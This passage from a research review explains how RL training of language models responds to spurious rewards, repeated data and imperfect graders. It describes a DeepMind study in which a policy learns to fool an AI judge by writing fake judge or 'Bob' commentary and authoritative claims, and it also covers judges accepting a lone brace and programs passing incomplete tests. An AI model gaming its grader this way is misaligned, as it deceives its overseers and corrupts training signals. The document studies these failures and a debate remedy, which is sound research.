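With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. The experiment undermines the random-reward results more than the one-problem result, because it used hundreds of problems and because Wang and colleagues had rewarded an answer that was right or nearly right. In the talk, Wang accepted that contamination "indeed happens" but denied that it overturns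 the paper's conclusion.

### Retrieval inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with uninformative or false rewards for signs that it was retrieving stored answers. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training with false rewards, the perplexity of the correct answers on MATH500 fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. The model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. Both perplexities rose in Llama and in OLMo, an open model from another developer.

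The team then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the untrained model produced the correct answers. It did for layers up to 20, after which the effect dropped sharply. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it. They could strengthen or weaken the gain on contaminated benchmarks by scaling particular neurons in these layers up or down.

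The study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the study sets out to show. A model that had learned to finish its answers would also go from wrong to right on some questions. The contrast with Llama and with LiveMathBench makes retrieval the more likely explanation on MATH500. The study does not show whether training on a single problem with a nearly correct reward also works through retrieval.

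### Results on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the one-problem training on five more models. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Sail problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general, not mathematical) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
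| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Llama is the only model from outside the Qwen family, since the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on long written solutions. Llama's gain of 1.5 points from training on one problem is too small to be strong evidence, because saving the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a different numerical precision shifted its average by two points. Training Llama on one problem and training it on the large pool did give similar results, but mainly because neither helped much.

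Llama and the DeepSeek model did not show the same long rise after saturation. Llama began to get worse before step 200 in almost every run. The DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, though it kept improving for longer when trained on four or 16 problems.

Some gains extended beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 48.0% to 52.0%, while training on the pool of 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better still.

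### Training on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that the grader accepted. The model scored 73.4% on MATH500 when trained with the more accurate 12.7, about the same as the 74.8% it scored with 12.8. It scored 64.4% with a large arbitrary number, which it never guessed and so was never rewarded for. It scored only 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model sometimes gave.

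In that last run, the model learned to produce the 4 reliably, and it did worse on other problems than when it earned no reward. A false positive that the model can find and repeat may do more harm than a grader that never gives a reward. Such errors seem to do less harm in larger pools of problems. When 60% of the 1,209 problems were labeled with random wrong answers, the average score fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% labeled wrong, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone.

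When the grader used the original answer, the model had little to exploit. The grader rewarded a number very close to the true one, and once the model gave that number every time, no trick could increase its reward. The model memorized the answer and eventually wrote nonsense around it, but it kept its gains on other problems.

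## Mathematics pools repeated up to a hundred times

Training runs in mathematics usually use thousands of problems and repeat each one at most a few dozen times, far less often than the single sail problem. Researchers have studied such runs by comparing pools of different sizes, following one pool over many passes, and looking for traces that training leaves on particular problems. The studies mostly used rules to grade final answers. They show when repetition stops helping and when it begins to hurt, but none measured whether the models were learning to exploit the grader.

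### Fewer problems, more repeats

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two 7B Qwen2.5 models, a base model and one already tuned to follow instructions, with GRPO on mathematics problems from a collection of about 50,000. In the reuse experiment, each run repeated a subset of the collection until it reached the same total number of samples.

Every run therefore made the same number of updates, and only the share of repeated material differed. Each run drew its own random subset, so an unlucky draw in one pool could not affect the others. Each subset kept the collection's mix of easy and hard problems and ordered them from easy to hard, with the same order on every pass. The team ran each configuration three times. The full study, which also compares model sizes, covers 54 experiments.

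Tan and colleagues measured test loss, the share of 500 held-out problems from the same collection that the model got wrong. It hardly changed up to 25 repeats. They describe moderate harm beyond that and clear overfitting at 100. They give no result for any specific number of repeats between 25 and 100, so the experiment does not show where the harm begins.

If the fixed total was the full 50,000 samples, 25 repeats correspond to a pool of 2,000 problems and 100 repeats to a pool of 500. At 512 problems per batch, the whole run would have been short, at about 98 batches, and the model with the smallest pool would have trained on every problem at every step. The team fitted a curve to the early progress of the 7B base model, and on that curve half of the achievable gain comes by about 3,700 samples. A model with 2,000 problems reaches that point before the end of its second pass. Later repeats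 had less left to improve or damage, which may be part of the reason that 25 repeats did no harm. A longer run with a larger pool and the same number of repeats might give a different result.

Reinforcement learning still tolerates more repetition than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes about four passes as the widely cited practical limit for pretraining, although Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text when developing Phi-4. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the penalty for repeating pretraining text rises more steeply for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text. Tan and colleagues tested repetition at only one model size, so a larger model might tolerate fewer than 25 repeats.

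Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used problems from the same collection and also found that models overfit sooner on smaller pools. On easy problems, the reward on validation problems (held-out tasks used to monitor training) fell while the training reward was still rising. Extra rollouts per problem therefore stopped helping earlier with a small pool.

### Twenty passes over one pool

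Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of further passes over a fixed pool in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes on the training problems of MATH, the collection of competition problems that also supplied the MATH500 test problems. The model attempted each problem eight times per pass, for a total of 160 attempts.

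During the first five passes, success rates on the training problems and MATH500 rose together. Over the next 15, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at around 72%. The model was getting better at the particular problems in its pool. It may have memorized some answers or learned to apply suitable methods to those problems more reliably. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the model on altered versions of the training problems, for example with different numbers.

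The run also had no comparison run on fresh problems, so something other than repetition may have stopped the progress on MATH500. The model may have reached its limit. This is plausible because, in the reuse experiment, training on fresh problems worked only slightly better than training on problems repeated 25 times. MATH500 is also a poor test for this model, which had probably seen many of the benchmark's problems in pretraining.

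Problems the model had nearly mastered, with seven or eight successes out of eight, grew from 16.0% of the training budget at first to 64.3% by the end. Under GRPO, such problems would teach the model little. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler reward of +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one. If training doesn't subtract the group's mean reward, even a fully solved problem keeps pushing the model towards the solutions it already prefers.

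They found the cost of this in a measure called Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*,

Pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Between passes 5 and 20, average single-try accuracy on two other benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

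Chen and colleagues explain the fall with the formula. If one rollout in eight succeeds, *p* is about 1/8, and Pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise it, but continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. By this measure, they count most updates in standard training as overtraining. That count is somewhat too high, because one success in eight can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, and its Pass@256 is 92%, so it still has room to improve.

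When the team updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, its Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Training only on problems with more successes lowered Pass@256, and higher success rates led to larger declines.

### Learning and forgetting

The set of problems a model solves can also change while its average score stays stable. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with the DAPO algorithm on the 17,000 DAPO problems, making 16 rollouts per visit, and compared pairs of checkpoints on validation problems. They use "learning rate", which usually means the size of an update, for the share of these problems that only the later checkpoint solves. The forgetting rate is the share that only the earlier one solves.

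The model kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but it also kept forgetting how to solve old ones. Forgetting rates often exceeded 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints. Accuracy rose while learning outpaced forgetting, then wavered or fell once forgetting caught up. Validation accuracy peaked at around step 300 and then declined, and training collapsed at around step 750 after a surge in the size of the gradients. Zeng and colleagues equate 750 steps with about 45 passes, so the peak came after about 18 passes.

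The forgetting rates come from a validation set of only 30 problems, the 2024 AIME, so a rate of 35% means about ten problems. The team sampled 32 solutions per problem at each checkpoint. If one success among the 32 counts as solving the problem, chance alone produces some apparent forgetting. A problem with a constant success rate of 3% would look solved at the earlier checkpoint and unsolved at the later one in about 24% of comparisons. But chance does not explain why distant checkpoints differed more than close ones, so at least part of the forgetting was real.

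Zeng and colleagues suspect that the collapse came from optimizing too long on a fixed set of problems. They did not test this with a larger pool, and some researchers they cite attribute similar collapses to mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model on them.

Results from their remedy, RLoop, suggest that the number of visits is not the only cause of the decline. RLoop trains for 200 steps, then returns to the model it started from and fine-tunes it on the successful rollouts from hard problems. The next 200 steps start from the fine-tuned model. After three rounds, or 600 steps on the same pool, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.35%, against 31.50% for 600 steps of uninterrupted training. Pass@32 was 55.73% against 48.29%. Gradients also stayed small with RLoop. Both methods used the same problems for the same number of steps,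 so the damage seems to depend partly on how far the model moves from its starting point during one uninterrupted run.

Some of the weight change may help only on the training problems. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) paused GRPO every ten steps and kept only the strongest single direction of the accumulated change in each weight matrix. On an arithmetic puzzle task, these models earned clearly lower training rewards than models trained with ordinary GRPO, but did almost as well on test puzzles. The discarded part apparently raised the training reward without adding much general skill at the puzzles, though removing it also lowered scores on safety tests. Ye and colleagues did not vary the number of passes over the training problems, so their result does not show whether repetition causes this part of the change.

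### More uniform reasoning on trained problems

Repeated training also makes a model's solutions to a training problem resemble each other more than its solutions to a new problem do. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO problems for about six passes, with 16 rollouts per problem on each pass. They sampled 32 solutions per problem at several checkpoints and found that the solutions became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

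To see which parts of the solutions were becoming more uniform, the team looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the solutions to a problem. Some restated the question, and others were stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". The fastest-growing group was mathematical steps, such as a particular equation. After 50 training steps, trained and new problems had almost the same number of these mathematical sequences, 856 and 840. After 200 steps, trained problems had 4,673 and new ones had 3,476. Much of the growing uniformity therefore affects everything the model writes, with an additional amount on trained problems.

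The model didn't settle on one fixed solution per problem. Most trained problems had two to four recurring approaches, and the detector that Zhang and colleagues built makes use of this. It works in four steps:

1. Sample 32 solutions to the problem.
2. Compute the edit distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.
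3. For each solution, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these 32 distances.

A low score suggests that the training pool included the problem. Averaging over all pairs of solutions would work less well, because if 16 solutions follow one approach and 16 follow another, about half of all pairs are far apart even though every solution has a close match.

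Across eight models, the detector reached an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one trained and one new problem, the detector ranks the trained one as more likely to come from the pool 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is high enough to show that training leaves a trace, but too low to determine whether a model trained on any particular problem.

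For the four models released by other developers, the trained problems came from the published training sets and the new ones from other sources, including recent competitions, so the detector may have picked up differences in difficulty or style. The other four models came from controlled runs that mixed 50 extra logic puzzles, each occurring three times, into a training set of 450 or 950. The comparison puzzles were of the same kind. The AUC in these runs ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and averaged about 0.68, so training on a puzzle a few times can be enough to leave a weak trace.

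The trace doesn't depend on the exact wording of a problem. When Zhang and colleagues had another model paraphrase the training problems, the AUC for one model fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Uniform solutions don't prove that a model memorized answers, because a model that has learned one good method for a problem will also repeat itself. In a model trained on both mathematics and programming, detection worked better for mathematics (0.80) than for programming (0.69), perhaps because programs can be written in more ways.

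### What a pass or fail can teach

Such a weak trace is consistent with the argument that a grader gives a model little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how many bits of information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, each token of text supplies up to about 16 bits at the start and about 3 for most of training. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole rollout, which may be more than 10,000 tokens long.

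The reward carries the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. A more predictable result reveals less. For a success rate *p*, the average information is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Success rate | Information per rollout |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

Each answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so specifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Supervised training shows the model the answer, which provides all 10 bits at once. In reinforcement learning, a model guessing at random is correct once in 1,000 attempts on average. At eight rollouts per visit, its first success comes after about 125 visits on average, more than any problem received in the runs above. Rewarding that one rollout then makes the answer only slightly more likely.

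By contrast, a model that already reaches the right answer in one attempt out of eight has a 66% chance of a success on its first visit, and it needs only log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to single out the answer. Reinforcement learning should therefore memorize answers fastest on problems that the model can already partly solve. In small experiments, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the theory that the number of attempts needed with a right-or-wrong reward grows in proportion to the range of possible answers. Models had to memorize a random number, and the results over 60 runs agreed with the theory.

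The same arithmetic suggests a limit on how much a model can store from rewards over a long run. In the 20-pass run on MATH, the rewards from 160 rollouts per problem supplied at most 160 bits about each one. That is more than enough for a short answer but far too little for a written solution of 10,000 tokens, which contains about 30,000 bits at 3 bits per token.

Experiments with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, also fit the argument. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA did as well in reinforcement learning as training the whole model. With 10,000 problems and 32 samples of each, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, while even the smallest set of extra weights for an 8B Llama model had three million weights.

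A grader that awards partial credit can exceed the one-bit limit, and *sft v rl* (2025) points out that rewards for individual tokens could convey much more information, because the amount would grow with the length of the rollout. A model may also learn less than the signal contains.

A more serious gap is that the argument counts only the information the grader provides, although the model writes the rollout. One reward can strengthen thousands of tokens that the model was already fairly likely to write, so a small amount of information can cause a large change in behaviour. A model can therefore end up repeating nearly the same long solution without receiving 30,000 bits about it. The argument also treats each problem separately, although the same habit can earn reward on many problems.

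### Sixteen passes in supervised fine-tuning

Near-perfect memorization in supervised fine-tuning builds up over several passes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that Olmo3-7B, an open model, correctly predicted 75.7% of the tokens in its training solutions after one pass over 51,200 examples. Its accuracy was 92.2% after eight passes over 6,400 examples, 98.0% after 16 passes over 3,200, and 100% after 32 passes over 1,600. Two Qwen3 models reached 97.7% and 99.9% after 16 passes.

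The reinforcement learning studies have no equivalent of this measure. Their closest evidence is that the gap between training and test success grows and the solutions become more alike, but both could have other causes.

The supervised models improved on other problems even when they had completely memorized their training examples. With the same number of updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on three reasoning benchmarks after one pass over the largest set, and 38.8% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Much of this gain came from learning to finish responses within the length limit. Models finished only 24% of their responses after one pass, compared with 89% after 32. Further repetition hurt some models more than others. Olmo3-7B still averaged 38.4% after 128 passes over 400 examples, but the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

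## An AI judge exploited sooner when the training set is cut to a fifth

The mathematics runs described so far mostly used a rule to compare final answers, which left the model little to exploit. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge decided the reward. They tracked how a model learned to fool the judge, then repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. With the smaller set, the whole process sped up and the model did worse on new problems.

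### A judge without the answer key

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed weights. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge because developers may come to use existing models to train more capable successors.

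The problems resembled those of the AIME competition, and the team split them evenly between the training and validation sets. For each problem, the policy reasons in a hidden section and then writes a visible solution. The judge reads the problem and the visible solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the reward is the fraction of times it accepts the answer, so six acceptances give 0.75. A badly formatted response gets −1.

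The judge never had access to the true answers. The team used them only to measure how often the policy and the judge were right, and to train a comparison model with an answer checker in place of the judge.

Each verdict falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines the four counts:

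MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means that the judge is always right, and an MCC of 0 means that its verdicts have no relation to correctness. In the following made-up example, the judge gives one verdict on each of 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 |
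| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 21 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 9 | 27 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The policy solves no more problems late in training than early, but its reward rises because the judge now accepts almost everything. The judge's share of correct verdicts drops only moderately, since most of the answers are correct anyway, while its MCC drops by two thirds. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, while simpler measures can look too good when one class is much larger.

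Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. The MCC could also fall if the policy stopped making obvious mistakes and the judge found the remaining ones harder to spot. In that case accuracy would rise, so a fall in both is better evidence of exploitation than a fall in MCC alone.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

In the run on the full training set, reward on the validation problems kept rising while the judge's MCC dropped steadily. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined. The model trained with the answer checker reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%. In a newsletter post with the same title as the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

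The policy began adding commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or by an opponent called Bob. According to the policy's prompt, Bob will search the solution for errors, but no opponent took part in these runs. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The solutions also relied on unjustified shortcuts and authoritative language, and some included claims that the problem was flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

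In one problem from the second half of training, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a pile in that order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The policy's answer was 128, based on the assumption that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent from it. Summing these *k* + 2 possibilities over all 128 combinations gives 704. The policy's solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

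The judge might have accepted this shortcut without the remarks. Impersonation appeared in nearly every output, so it must also have accompanied many correct answers. To measure its effect, the researchers would have to delete the remarks and run the judge again on the edited outputs.

Exploitation also began sooner when Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The same happened when the judge had to choose between two solutions, because its preference was often based on something other than correctness.

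The study is mainly about a remedy called debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides, and earns more reward the more often the judge rejects it. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes about 45% of the gap to the answer checker. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the critic learned to exploit the judge, and accuracy collapsed.

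### Training on a fifth of the problems

For the smaller experiment, Kenton and colleagues drew a random 20% of the training problems and kept all other settings the same. At any given step, the policy had therefore visited each problem five times as often as in the full run. They did this once with the judge and once with the answer checker as the source of reward, and describe the results relative to the full training set:

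| | AI judge | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on training problems | Rose faster | Rose faster |
| Reward on validation problems | Rose more slowly after an initial period | Lower |
| Accuracy on validation problems | Worse | Lower |
| Gap between training and validation reward | Widened a little | Widened a lot |

They report that the training dynamics were the same as in the main experiment, but faster and with worse generalization, and conclude that smaller datasets lead to faster reward hacking.

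Training reward also rose faster with fewer problems when an answer checker did the grading, even though there was no judge to fool. A faster rise is therefore not in itself evidence of exploitation. Memorizing answers, for example, could raise training reward under both graders.

The slower rise of validation reward under the judge is harder to reconcile with earlier exploitation. If the policy had simply learned the same tricks sooner, reward on new problems should have risen sooner too. But the policy may have solved fewer of the new problems correctly, which would lower its reward even if the judge accepted the same share of its wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, as in the early column of the made-up example, a policy with 70% accuracy gets an average reward of 0.72 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.66. The policy may also have learned quirks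 of the judge that are specific to the training tasks and don't raise reward on new problems.

### Exploits that carry over to new problems

Kenton and colleagues infer from the small gap under the judge that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve mathematics correctly. They suggest that a judge may make much the same errors on all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, a few exploitable problems could greatly change how the policy behaves on other problems.

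Part of the small gap, however, follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Leaving out formatting penalties, the average reward is

reward = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

If *s* and *f* are the same for training and validation problems, then

gap in reward = gap in accuracy × (*s* − *f*)

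For a perfect answer checker, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, so a 20-point gap in accuracy gives a 20-point gap in reward. For the judge in the early column, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30, so the same gap in accuracy gives only a 12-point gap in reward. In the late column, *s* is about 0.99 and *f* is 0.90, and the gap in reward is less than 2 points. A policy could therefore memorize as much under the judge as under the answer checker with little visible sign of it in the reward.

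In the full-data run, the judge's MCC fell on problems outside the training set because the policy had become better at getting wrong answers accepted on those problems. This is better evidence that exploits carry over than a small gap in reward, which would also appear if the judge had been this lenient from the start and the policy had learned no tricks.

The tricks also support this reading, because a claim that Bob has found no flaws fits any problem, while a method for counting typing orders helps with only a few. Other judges have faults that can be exploited just as widely. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems.

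But if exploits work on almost any problem, they are loopholes in the grader as a whole, and a smaller training set should not make those easier to find. Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation began after a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits, and this by itself also implies that the number of problems should have no effect. That exploits carry over between problems therefore explains the small gap, but not why exploitation began sooner with the smaller training set.

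### Faster learning from smaller datasets

Research on supervised learning may explain the speed-up. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on three mathematical tasks, such as finding greatest common divisors. For the same number of training steps, models trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples did better than models trained once on a larger set.

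*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers a reason. In one of its tasks, called sparse parity, each input is a list of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct output is the product of six of them, and the network has to discover which six. A two-layer network that trained on all 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million) at every step needed more than 2,000 steps to learn the task. With a random sample of 16,384 inputs, it needed about 1,500. Each of these steps also used 64 times less compute, so learning the task took about 100 times less compute in total.

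Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller sample's advantage to chance patterns in it. Its examples did not come up more often, since both networks processed each of their examples exactly once per step. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but its updates are proportional to the weights of the second layer, which start out very small. A random sample of *N* examples contains accidental correlations of around 1/√*N*. These correlations make the second layer's weights grow, and the first layer then learns faster. Cutting a sample to a fifth makes the accidental correlations about √5, or 2.2, times as large.

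To test this, the team first trained networks on a small sample with random labels, which contain no information about the task, and then on the real task. This sped up training about as much as a small sample with correct labels did. Suitable starting weights or learning rates for each layer could remove most or all of the small sample's advantage. Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of steps for a simplified network that trains first on a small sample and then on all possible inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit grows with the fourth root of *N*, so a sample a fifth as large would lower it by about a third.

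This mechanism may not apply to the DeepMind runs. The parity networks started from small random weights, while the Gemini policy had already gone through pretraining and fine-tuning, so the weights in its layers had already grown. The parity networks also learned from correct outputs rather than from rewards for their own attempts. Liu and colleagues do not expect the effect in much ordinary text, though they consider it possible in structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

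*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that pretrained language models can also benefit from repeating a small set in supervised fine-tuning. The advantage persisted even when the models trained on written solutions with wrong final answers, which resembles the result with random labels. The cause in language models is still unknown. In that study, repetition improved results on new problems, whereas the DeepMind policy did worse on them. The comparison would fit better if the smaller set sped up the learning of exploits more than the learning of mathematics, but nobody has tested this.

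A simpler possibility is that the policy runs out of problems it can still learn to solve correctly sooner. After five times as many attempts at each problem, it may solve most of those within its reach every time. In an algorithm like GRPO, those problems then supply no gradient, and a growing share of the updates comes from problems the policy cannot solve, where an answer that fools the judge gets a higher reward than the rejected ones and is reinforced. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems in their experiments. However, DeepMind used a proprietary training algorithm, which may not weight rollouts this way.

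### One subset size and few runs

Kenton and colleagues report only one smaller set, so their results cannot show whether exploitation begins earlier in proportion to the number of problems or only once the set falls below some size. The problem collection is proprietary, and they give neither its size nor the number of training steps, only the percentage of training completed. Nobody outside the company can calculate how many times the policy trained on each problem, or compare the result with the 25 repeats that did little harm in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also do not set a threshold for the onset of exploitation, so they give no figure for how much sooner it began.

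The full-data results come from three runs with the judge and one with the answer checker, and the study does not report the number of runs for the smaller set. Chance can shift the onset considerably between runs with identical settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited one. They ran each of eight training setups ten times. When they split each setup's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average.

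Which problems are kept may also matter. Deng and colleagues estimated how much rewarding exploits on one task increased exploitation on others, and found that some tasks spread it more than others. A random fifth of the DeepMind problems could by chance contain many or few such problems. Training on several random subsets of the same size would separate the effect of having fewer problems from the effect of which ones were drawn.

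## 250 programming tasks with incomplete tests

The DeepMind policy learned to fool a judge whose weaknesses applied to almost any problem. In programming, many grading faults affect only one task, because each task has its own tests, which leave out different cases. An experiment from July 2026 measured how such faults affect training. The researcher preregistered the tasks, measures and main decision rules, then trained three small language models on the same 250 tasks with a weaker and a stricter set of tests. The weaker tests rewarded many wrong programs, but these programs' share of the rewards did not grow, and the models trained with the weaker tests did about as well on new tasks as those trained with the stricter ones. Each task came up only about three times, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavy repetition.

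### Two sets of tests for the same tasks

The tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Programs earned reward for passing the original tests in one group of runs and the extra tests in the other. Both groups used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of compute.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The researcher repeated the experiment with DeepSeek's 1.3B coding model and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, following a second plan finalized before there was any data from either model. Each model was trained five times with each set of tests, and each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per task.

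The reward counts reveal how often each task came up. The 15 runs with the extra tests produced 39,584 rewarded rollouts, at average success rates of 50.4%, 37.0% and 36.3% for the three models. This implies about 96,000 rollouts in all, or 6,400 per run and 16 per step. With eight rollouts per task, each step must have used two tasks, so

visits per task = 400 × 2 / 250 = 3.2

A run therefore made about 26 attempts at each task. Tan and colleagues found little harm from repeating mathematics problems 25 times, which is about eight times as many visits as each task received in this run.

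### Persistent and random grading errors

When a task is missing a test, the same wrong programs earn the reward every time the task comes up. For example, the program that treats every odd number as prime always passes its task's incomplete tests, so the model earns the reward each time it writes that program.

Random errors behave differently. If a grader accepted wrong programs with a probability of 15%, independently each time, the odd-number program would pass on all three visits only 0.3% of the time (0.15³). The grader would reject most attempts at it, so the model would not be consistently rewarded for writing it.

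Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if, for a given true verdict, it does not depend on the task or the output, and systematic if it depends on both. Systematic errors are the only ones a model can learn to trigger or avoid. To explain why studies of imperfect graders seem to disagree, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also separates labels flipped at random from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

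*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested random errors on MBPP with the larger Qwen3 8B. In the main experiment, the grader sometimes reversed every test result for all eight rollouts in a group, with a new random draw at each visit to a task. Up to an error rate of 20%, the average validation score stayed within one point of the score from error-free training, though runs varied enough that the results at 20% are also compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

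The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, then

average advantage = (1 − *p*) × advantage − *p* × advantage = (1 − 2*p*) × advantage

At an error rate of 20%, the average push is 60% as strong as it would be without errors, but it still points in the right direction. Other kinds of random error did more damage. When the grader reversed individual test results independently at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.854, compared with 0.891 when it reversed whole groups at the same rate.

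More visits to a task help average out random grading errors, but not errors from a missing test, because the test is missing every time. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots like this.

### How much reward went to wrong programs

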